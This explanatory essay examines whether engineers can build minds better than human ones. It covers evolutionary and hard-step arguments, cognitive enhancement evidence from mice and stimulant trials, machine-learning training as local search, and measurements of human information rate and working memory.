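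*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting human-level AI, describes these animals as unbiased evidence. They are unbiased evidence about whatever each line evolved separately, but not about what they all inherited. Nervous systems like ours may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may by great luck have had neurons that were unusually easy to build on. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists this as one of three possibilities. The others are that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, and that there is a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and our own. The lack of a second human-level species does not show which is correct, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

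The time at which intelligence appeared on Earth provides more evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so about four-fifths of its habitable time has passed. Among similar planets where intelligence appears before time runs out, the share where it appears this early is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps that is 21 percent, the figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For 20 steps it is about 1 percent, and for hundreds it is practically zero.

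The history of life could therefore have involved extreme luck at a few steps, but not at hundreds. In the model, hard steps also tend to be spread out. Even if the last of seven hard steps occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, the chance that another did too is less than 1 percent. So the change from an ape's brain to ours probably did not need a long run of lucky accidents.

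The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. Nothing in biology suggests that the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that we are an exception. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this is evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. They conclude that the evolutionary argument has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption.

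The argument therefore survives in a weaker form. Some of the steps that might have needed extreme luck, such as the origin of life, do not matter to an engineer who has electricity and chips. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument also requires that whatever was not too hard for evolution is not too hard for engineers. Evidence for this has to come from engineering, because engineers appeared only very recently in the history of life.

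### Rerunning evolution

Engineers could try to get round this by running evolution itself on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power that would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. The simplest common model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second of simulated time, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote did about 10¹⁶, and the fastest in 2025 did just under 2 × 10¹⁸.

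Using other models of neurons, Shulman and Bostrom estimate a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The lower end looks like a mistake, because even their model that needs the least computation, about one calculation per second for each neuron, gives 10³⁴. All these figures leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings.

On the other hand, an engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection acts on many traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that nobody knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they doubt that the savings would be enough.

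Better-informed mutations can make an evolutionary search more efficient. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program and an automatic test scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. This shows that an artificial search by variation and selection need not rely on random errors, though it is far from evolving a mind, and the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human work.

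### Methods that can be extended

The evolutionary argument, if it works, shows only that AI can match human intelligence. To argue that AI can exceed it, Chalmers introduces the extendible method, a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend that method, and the result will be an AI more intelligent than any human.

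Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible to greater intelligence, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising, because engineers can usually improve a program, train a system for longer or change a selection rule. Chalmers also allows that copied brains might help researchers find an extendible method.

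By this definition an extendible method is easy to improve, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether human-level AI will come from one. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are already at a global or local maximum of intelligence. He also considers the objection that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Such a limit would be a strange coincidence, because nothing about the difficulty of designing minds suggests that the most intelligent mind a species can design should be exactly as intelligent as the species itself.

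Diminishing returns are a more plausible obstacle. Chalmers imagines that a 10 percent increase in intelligence might allow only a 5 percent increase in the next generation of machines, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the increases kept halving, the total increase would never exceed about 21 percent. That would rule out Good's runaway sequence of better and better machines, but engineers would still have improved on human minds at the first step.

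### Small changes to a well-adjusted brain

If systems like us are at a local maximum, nearly every small change to a human brain will make it worse, even though much better minds may be possible. This matters more to drug developers than to machine designers, because a drug alters a few processes in an existing brain, while a machine designer can start from any design.

But a brain at a local optimum for fitness may not be at a local optimum for each mental ability. Suppose that a brain divides a fixed resource between two abilities, A and B, that each ability equals the square root of its share, and that fitness depends on their sum. Fitness is highest with an even split, which puts each ability at 0.707. Moving to a 60/40 split raises A by 0.067 and lowers B by 0.075, so the total hardly changes. Moving to 90/10 raises A by 0.24 and lowers B by 0.39.

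Any change from the even split loses more than it gains, so selection would keep the brain there. But someone who cares twice as much about A as about B would do best with an 80/20 split. An enhancement can therefore be worthwhile even if the brain is perfectly adjusted for fitness. The person who takes it should still expect to lose something, and the loss grows relative to the gain as the change gets larger.

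### Why we have not already evolved it

Bostrom and colleagues turn this expectation into a test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They ask why, if a proposed enhancement would be beneficial, we have not already evolved it. They group the acceptable answers into three categories: altered trade-offs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

An altered trade-off is one that suited our ancestors but no longer suits us, because resources or demands have changed. The brain's heavy use of energy, especially in infancy, is a much smaller problem for people with plenty of food than it was for hunter-gatherers, and caesarean sections have made the width of the birth canal less important. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy might pass the test.

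Demands have changed as well. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while an office worker needs to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. More capacity for handling abstract symbols might be worth having today even if it left less of the cortex for smell or navigation. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are harder to judge. People could now replace the energy that sleep saves by eating more, but sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands, so we can't tell what a person would lose by sleeping less.

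Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that selection could not reach or has not reached yet. Bostrom and colleagues caution that although evolution could not have made a silicon memory chip, if living tissue could have provided the same extra memory in another way, we still need to know why that didn't evolve. They give a better example, the ε4 variant of the *APOE* gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may help the nervous system develop. An engineer might one day keep the variant active in children and silence it in adults.

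They also suggest looking for helpful variants that selection has only recently begun to spread, and note evidence of this for two genes involved in brain development, *microcephalin* and *ASPM*. But Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, who led one of the original studies, reported with colleagues in 2007 that neither gene's variant was associated with higher intelligence. So even if selection did favour a variant of a brain gene, it may not have done so because the variant made anyone cleverer.

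Value discordance means we want something other than fitness. People quickly get used to good fortune, which may have kept our ancestors striving, but most of us would prefer the pleasure to last. A drug that raised a person's usual level of happiness might therefore be good for them even if it would have reduced their ancestors' fitness. The same reasoning could apply to a pill for long-term memory. Bostrom and colleagues advise looking for the effect that would have reduced fitness. If nobody can identify one, the drug may still have a serious side effect that appears only years later.

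### How much a larger brain would help

Bostrom and colleagues support their discussion of brain growth with a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive capacity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes how the correlation fell as samples grew. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 8,000 people and found 0.24. The average was 0.30 in published studies but 0.17 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish strong results.

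Nave's team then analysed brain scans of 13,608 British adults. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the method that gave the most striking answer. After adjusting for height, sex, age, social position and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19.

That figure is probably a little low, because the intelligence test lasted only two minutes and short tests are imprecise. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests on people from the same database and found 0.28. The largest combined analysis, by Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, covers more than 26,000 people and again gives 0.24. When they repeated the calculation with many choices of studies and methods, most of the reasonable choices gave results in the mid-0.20s,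 and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

The difference between a correlation of 0.4 and one of 0.24 is large in practice. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so for a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than another's, a correlation of 0.4 predicts an advantage of 6 points, and a correlation of 0.24 predicts 3.6. Brain size accounts for a share of the variation in scores equal to the square of the correlation, which is 16 percent at 0.4 and about 6 percent at 0.24.

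A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone made a brain larger. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* provides some evidence of a causal effect, reporting that genetic variants linked to a larger head in infancy are also linked to better scores on intelligence tests. However, the same variants might affect intelligence in other ways. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that men's and women's brains differ substantially in size although their average intelligence differs little or not at all, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size. The trade-off that Bostrom and colleagues describe is real, but adjusting it would probably bring a smaller benefit than their figure suggests.

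### Evolution as a master engineer

Their challenge starts by likening evolution to a "surpassingly great engineer", but they use the comparison to find where it fails. Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, reject the comparison. They argue that unassisted evolution works under severe constraints and destroys life on a massive scale, and that deliberate genetic changes could remove many of the constraints. In an interview quoted in The New Atlantis, Buchanan says that people who see a human being as the work of a master engineer will almost inevitably expect any attempt at improvement to end in disaster.

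Bostrom and colleagues reply that they do not assume evolution produces optimal designs. If someone using their test overestimates how good evolution's designs are, the test will raise too many false alarms, but an enhancement that still passes will look even safer. This is a fair defence against the charge of recklessness, but it does less to answer Powell and Buchanan's complaint, which is about the false alarms. Someone who assumes that every unexplained feature of the body solves some hidden problem will reject enhancements that would have worked.

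The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Powell and Buchanan also find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and call for cautious rules of thumb for genetic changes. Powell, Kahane and Savulescu (2012) add that the way organisms develop puts sobering limits on what genetic engineering can achieve, and that thinking of genes as a blueprint is misleading. Changing a gene can alter many parts of a growing body, whereas an engineer would expect a change to a blueprint to affect one part of the building. The freedom to make several genetic changes at once is therefore useful only to someone who can predict how they will interact.

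### Mice that learn faster

The best-known attempt to improve a mammal's memory by changing a gene involved NMDA receptors, which help strengthen synapses when an animal learns. An NMDA receptor lets current through when a chemical signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active, so it detects events that happen together. Receptors with a component called NR2B stay open longer, which makes it easier to link events slightly apart in time. Young animals have more NR2B than adults.

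In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B that were active in the front part of the brain. They let these mice and ordinary mice explore two objects for five minutes, and later replaced one object with a new one. A mouse that remembers the old object spends more time on the new one. The two groups did equally well after an hour. The altered mice remembered better after one day and three days, but not after a week. They also learned faster to find a platform hidden under water and to associate a place or a sound with an electric shock.

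Two years later, Feng Wei and colleagues tested how such mice respond to pain. The altered mice reacted to brief heat as ordinary mice did, but more strongly to injections that caused lasting inflammation. Bostrom and colleagues mention the mice as an example of a hidden drawback, since greater sensitivity to pain would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild.

The experiments show that a single genetic change can improve several kinds of learning, so mouse brains are not at a local optimum for learning, though they may be at one for fitness. But nobody has shown that pain is the reason ordinary mice have less NR2B as adults. Laboratory mice also have regular meals and no predators, so studying them reveals little about the disadvantages the change would have in the wild.

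### Drugs that increase effort

Stimulants are the enhancement people most often try on themselves. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of them on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the choices are a 6-kilogram item worth $12 and two 5-kilogram items worth $9 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilogram, which is the $12 one, but then nothing else fits. Swapping it for one of the others lowers the total to $9, while replacing it with both gives the best total, $18. The $12 choice is therefore a local optimum, and a person has to plan to get past it.

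Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 took part in four sessions at least a week apart. They received 30 milligrams of methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil and a placebo, one per session in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. In each session they attempted each of eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

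Across all sessions, the participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The value of the items they chose was slightly but significantly lower on the drugs. Yet they worked harder, spending about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moving six or seven more items in and out of the bag. The increases with modafinil were smaller and might have been due to chance. Each move added less value on all three drugs than on the placebo. On the drugs, people's first full bag also shared fewer items with the best answer, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically.

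Individual results varied widely around the average. People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, and vice versa. Those who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs act in similar ways. Because there were only 40 participants, each taking a single dose, these individual patterns are less certain than the average increase in effort.

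Other studies have found that stimulants mainly help those who do worse without them. In 2005 Delia Randall and two colleagues found that modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQs in their sample but not of those with higher IQs. A simple model shows how more focus can help one person and harm another. Suppose someone who picks berries from a bush for *t* minutes gets a fraction 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*) of them, and takes five minutes to reach the next bush. Leaving each bush after about 2.9 minutes gives the highest average harvest per minute. Someone who usually leaves after one minute would harvest 39 percent more per minute by staying that long. Someone who already leaves at the best time would harvest 36 percent less per minute if a drug kept them at each bush for ten minutes.

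Many mental tasks require a similar decision about when to abandon one approach for another. Extra persistence is harmful where people already make that decision well. Memory seems to be different, at least over short periods. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people mostly when they must recall or recognise something after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a combined analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions).

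Existing drugs provide little evidence that engineers can improve a healthy brain, and the mice provide somewhat more. But both kinds of experiment change only one or two things in a working brain, and a local optimum would limit small changes like these the most. We can't infer from their modest results how well people can do when they build something new.

### Training as a search by small steps

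Most of today's AI systems are neural networks that engineers produce by machine learning. Such a network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which can run into the billions. During training, a program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates, for every weight *w*, the slope of the error, which is how fast it would rise if *w* increased. It then replaces *w* with

*w* − (step size × slope)

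and repeats the process with new examples. This is much more efficient than waiting for random mutations, because each step adjusts all the weights at once in a helpful direction. But it is still a local search. The program never compares the network with a very different one, and training can stop where no small change reduces the error.

In practice, training a large neural network gets stuck less often than one might expect because, as with a long stretch of DNA, there are many directions in which it can improve. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that in large networks, most points where the slope is zero still have some direction in which the error decreases. Random variation in the training examples also helps move the weights away from these points.

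Training cannot find a solution that the network's structure does not allow. Suppose an artificial neuron has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only if exactly one of them is 1. It calculates *ax* + *by* + *c* and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. To be right when only one input is 1, it needs *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* to be positive, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* is positive too. To be right when both inputs are 0, it needs *c* to be zero or less. But then *a* + *b* + *c* is also positive, and the neuron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1. An engineer can make the problem solvable by adding two neurons between the inputs and this one.

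A network's size limits it in a similar way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that their error in predicting text roughly followed the formula

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in words and pieces of words. With unlimited text, the last term disappears. A network with a billion weights could then never get below about 2.04, while one with 100 billion could reach 1.76. Later researchers corrected the constants, but on any version of the formula a small network eventually gains almost nothing from more training, and a larger one can still improve.

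Changing the objective changes what counts as an error. A network that can no longer improve at predicting the next word may still have a lot to learn once its developers start rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical problems.

The advantage claimed for designers in step 5 of the six-step argument therefore applies to only part of machine learning. Training works by small steps, as selection does. Designers escape the limits of small steps mainly by changing the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the objective or the scale. Evolution has changed all of these too, through gene duplication, new living conditions and larger brains. Engineers also usually choose a new architecture by modifying one that already works and testing whether the result is better, so much of their search is local too.

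Unlike natural selection, engineers can keep working on a design that is worse than its rivals. Researchers continued to develop neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s, when other methods often gave better results, because they expected the networks to improve with more data and faster computers. An animal lineage at a similar disadvantage would probably have died out before conditions changed in its favor.

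## What has been measured about human thinking speed and memory

Anyone trying to build a better mind than ours needs measurements of what ours can do. Psychologists have been timing people at mental tasks and counting what they remember since the nineteenth century. Many of the resulting figures are performance limits for a single task. Researchers have also proposed figures for the mind as a whole, which depend heavily on what the researchers choose to count.

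### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human perception, thought and action all run at about 10 bits per second. They collected results from almost a century of psychology, along with world records in games and memory contests, and converted each one into bits, without doing any new experiments.

The conversion starts from how well an observer could predict what a person will do in the next second. If the possible actions have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the observer's uncertainty in bits is

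*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If four actions are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one will occur is 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, the uncertainty is only about 0.24 bits, because an observer will nearly always guess right. Zheng and Meister leave out every difference that doesn't matter to the task. A typist who presses a key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 produces the same text, so the extra millisecond adds no information.

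Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. A keyboard with 32 keys might seem to give 5 bits per keystroke. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, as Claude Shannon estimated in 1951. The rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Expert typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so typing only two per second would convey close to 10 bits per second.

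Slow fingers could explain the typist's rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In 2023 Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in a record 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent studying the cube before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so Cherry took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If their hands were the main obstacle, the turning should take much longer. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

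Memory contests give similar rates. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders, so memorising its order means storing about 226 bits of information. The 2018 record holder did this after looking at the pack for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. He or she had to wait until five minutes after first seeing the pack to recall it. Rates are lower over longer study periods. The record for binary digits studied over five minutes is 1,467, or 4.9 bits per second.

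| Task | Bits per second | What the calculation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 | Digits recalled correctly |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 | Choices among equally likely lights |
| Typing English | 10 | Characters, at 1 bit each |
| Moving quickly between targets | 10–12 | Distance and target size |
| Studying a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 | Possible arrangements |
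| Listening to narration | 13 | Characters, at 1 bit each |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | Possible orders |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Characters, at 1 bit each |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | Objects, from about 1,000 nouns |

### Why the figures range from 5 to 50

Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* puts human thinking speed at about 5 to 20 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister's figures go up to 50. The highest figures, for speech, reading and recognising drawings, all come from generous counting methods.

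Two estimates of the information rate of speech differ by a factor of three. English narration at 160 words per minute carries about 13 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit. In a 2019 study, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated 39 bits per second by multiplying the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable. They found that speakers of faster languages put less information into each syllable, so all 17 languages had similar rates. But they allowed only for how well one syllable predicts the next. After "happy birthday to", a listener can predict the next word from the whole phrase, and a method that looks back one syllable misses most of that predictability. Zheng and Meister note that the true rate must therefore be lower. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language*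 (2025) cites a separate estimate of about 13 bits per second, based on words instead of sounds.

If the eyes pause for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time and take in 7 to 9 new letters at each pause, reading speed would be 336 to 540 words per minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the usual speed for non-fiction as about 238 words per minute, which is about 20 bits per second at 1 bit per character.

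Zheng and Meister estimated the rate for recognizing drawings from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most of the 50 participants could name two. If each name is one of 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But people keep a fading image of a display for a moment after it disappears, as George Sperling showed in 1960. If that gave the participants a full second to work with, the rate was 20 bits per second.

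Zheng and Meister's figure for expert Tetris, about 7 bits per second, is too low. They say the most flexible piece can go in 36 positions, which is 5.2 bits, and that the best players place three or four pieces per second. Multiplying these gives 16 to 21 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates that people can deliberately control their own thinking at a rate of 3 to 4 bits per second.

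With these corrections, most of the rates fall between about 4 and 21 bits per second, so "about 10" is a fair summary but not a constant. In 1970 two researchers reported a much higher rate, about 83 bits per second, for a person who memorised a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes. They reported that on a later day the person mentally combined it with another pattern to see an image in depth. No one seems to have reported a second case.

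### What enters the senses

Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits per second of behaviour with about a billion bits per second entering the senses. They base the larger number on the cones, the eye cells that detect colour and fine detail. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times per second. A standard formula for noisy signals gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second, for each cone. Six million cones can therefore carry 1.6 billion bits per second from one eye.

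Much less information than this reaches the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries 50 spikes per second and each spike carries 2 bits, the nerve carries 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million bits per second, which researchers obtained by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. The ratio of input to behaviour is therefore between 1 million and 10 million at the optic nerve, compared with 100 million at the cones.

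Zheng and Meister also treat predictable information differently on the two sides of their comparison. They count only 1 bit per typed character because the rest is predictable, but their figure for the cones is the most that the cells could carry. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones often receive nearly the same light, so they carry much less new information than that. Even after a generous allowance for this, the gap is very large, so people use only a tiny part of what they see at any moment.

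Zheng and Meister also point out that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person, but this comparison is only rough. *Information Theory and Cognition* (Sayood, 2018) reviews estimates for single neurons from 3 to 4,000 bits per second, depending on the type of neuron and on whether the information is in its firing rate or in the exact timing of its spikes. Most researchers consider the highest figure far too optimistic. A neuron's spikes also carry information about its own inputs, and most of that may have nothing to do with the person's task.

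### Movements that people don't think about

In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but objects that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, which would make the total vastly higher. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue in a published comment that this kind of control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

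Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* tries to put a number on it. Paradromics makes brain implants, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. It counts 14 major groups of joints, gives each one 10 possible positions and samples them 10 times per second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second.

This calculation makes the mistake of counting every key on the keyboard. It treats all positions as equally likely and all joints as independent, but a person's knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, and the hip and ankle move with it. The number also depends on how finely one divides the positions. Using 100 positions per joint instead of 10 doubles it to 930.

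Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by requiring a task, because the task determines which differences matter. Paul Fitts showed in 1954 how to do this for arm movements. If a target is *W* wide and *D* away, the difficulty of hitting it is log₂(2*D*/*W*) bits. Moving 16 centimetres to a target 1 centimetre wide has a difficulty of 5 bits, so someone who does it in half a second achieves 10 bits per second. Practised participants in Fitts's experiments reached 10 to 12 bits per second, but they aimed one arm at one target at a time. Someone who trips and regains their balance has to control the legs, trunk and arms together, and Zheng and Meister have no comparable figure for that.

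They do reply to a related objection, that the brain might take in a lot of information unconsciously. Their example is an experiment that raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, which altered the wiring of their visual cortex. A kitten normally sees edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw a range of only about 40 degrees, allowing for head movements. Learning this change perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, and describing the range more precisely would take only a few more. In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister concedes that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but says there is no known example.

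The evidence from the kittens is a reasonable answer to the idea that the brain secretly records everything it sees, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point, which is about controlling movement from moment to moment, not about learning.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers an interpretation that fits both sides, in which 10 bits per second is the rate of a person's deliberate, high-level choices, not of everything the brain computes. Someone solving a Rubik's cube, for example, chooses which face to turn, or which practised sequence to use, a few times per second. Each choice sets off precise finger movements, constantly corrected by touch and sight, but these all serve the same choice, so they don't add to the rate.

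### Whether engineers could raise the limit

Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as saying that nature has built a speed limit into conscious thought, and that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass it. Zheng and Meister similarly expect the brain implant through which Elon Musk plans to communicate with computers to carry about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

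Measurements suggest that people take in information and act on it at similar rates, so replacing the hands with electrodes would remove only one of several slow steps. But all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and brains. Jiang points out that such data cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and calls the size of that stream an empirical question.

Existing implants have been too slow to show whether the brain can send information faster than the hand can. Zheng and Meister mention one that turns imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes intended speech at 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second. Devices outside the skull can be slower still. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people pointing at targets achieved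 about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband-style interface.

Nobody knows what causes the limit either. People can follow only one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Psychologists often explain this by a shortage of some mental resource, but Zheng and Meister find no convincing account of what that resource is. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, because one realistic simulation of decision-making uses only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit under a square millimetre of the cortex's surface.

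Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought may handle one thing at a time because it inherited this limit from the earliest brains. Those brains steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can only go one way at a time. Zheng and Meister also suggest that billions of neurons may be needed to switch quickly between small tasks, as a driver does when looking from the road to the mirror to the speedometer.

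Zador also thinks that the limit probably comes from our evolutionary history, but this explanation weakens the claim that engineers could not bypass it, because a new design would not have to inherit it. The limit might still be impossible to remove from a living brain, because so much else has developed around it. However, a copied brain running 1,000 times faster on other hardware would make about 10,000 bits' worth of choices in each second of ordinary time, even though it could still have only one train of thought.

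### Seven items or four

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, such as a telephone number they are about to dial. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller observed that most adults can repeat back a list of about seven items.

Miller noticed that the number of items people can remember hardly depends on how much information each item carries. People can repeat about nine binary digits, seven or eight decimal digits or five one-syllable words. Nine binary digits carry 9 bits, seven decimal digits carry about 23, and five words chosen from a list of 1,000 carry about 50. If working memory held a fixed number of bits, someone whose limit was nine binary digits could not remember three decimal digits or even one of those words.

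Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as a unit. The letters F, B and I are three chunks to someone who has never heard of the FBI and one chunk to most Americans. Miller described a colleague, Sidney Smith, who learned to convert binary digits into larger units, for example by replacing 101 with 5. With practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake.

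In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that the true limit of short-term memory is closer to four items. When people hear a telephone number, they can group the digits and repeat them silently, so how many they recall depends partly on those techniques. Cowan reviewed experiments that made grouping and repetition difficult, for instance by stopping a list without warning and asking for the last few items. People typically recalled three to five.

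Experiments with pictures give a similar number. In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel briefly showed people an array of coloured squares, then a second array in which one colour might have changed. People almost always noticed a change when there were up to three squares, but made more and more mistakes as the number rose to four and beyond.

The estimates of seven and four items for short-term memory may describe the same limit. Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman reported in 2012 that people could remember more digits when simple patterns, such as 2, 4, 6, made the lists easier to compress. The limit was about three or four chunks after compression, enough to hold about seven ordinary digits.

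In 2008, Paul Bays and Masud Husain asked participants to judge which way an object had moved or turned since they last saw it. Participants' judgements became less precise when they had to remember two objects instead of one, and kept getting worse as the number of objects grew. Bays and Husain concluded that working memory is a limited resource that people can divide among any number of objects, rather than a set of four slots. Researchers still disagree about this, but on either view "four items" is an incomplete description, because the number of things someone can remember depends on how accurately they have to remember them.

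### From 7 digits to 79

In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student of average memory could repeat 79 random digits, up from 7, after more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half. That is an increase from about 23 bits to 262. A researcher read out the digits, one per second, and the student tried to repeat them. After a correct answer, the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter.

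The student was a keen long-distance runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times. The digits 3492, for example, became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a world record for the mile at that time. Other groups became people's ages or dates. The student then combined the groups into larger ones, which made it possible to recall them in order. When the researchers gave the student digits that did not make plausible running times, performance fell sharply.

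The training built up a set of associations in long-term memory and a quick way of using them, but it did not enlarge working memory itself. When the researchers switched from digits to consonants, the student could remember only about six. Each group of digits also remained small, and the student rarely combined more than three or four groups into a larger one.

Knowledge has a similar effect in chess. In 1973 Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master recognized familiar groups of pieces in a real position, and a random board contains very few.

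Because of chunking, the number of chunks a person can remember can be fixed even if the number of digits, chess pieces or bits is not. A chunk can contain as much as the person has learned to associate with it, and nobody has found a maximum. A machine that repeats 20 digits does better than almost any untrained adult but much worse than this student. Anyone comparing a machine with a person has to say how much practice the person has had and whether aids such as pencil and paper are allowed.

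The student's performance after practice was still consistent with Zheng and Meister's estimate. The digits arrived at one per second, so the student took in only 3.3 bits per second even when recalling all 79.

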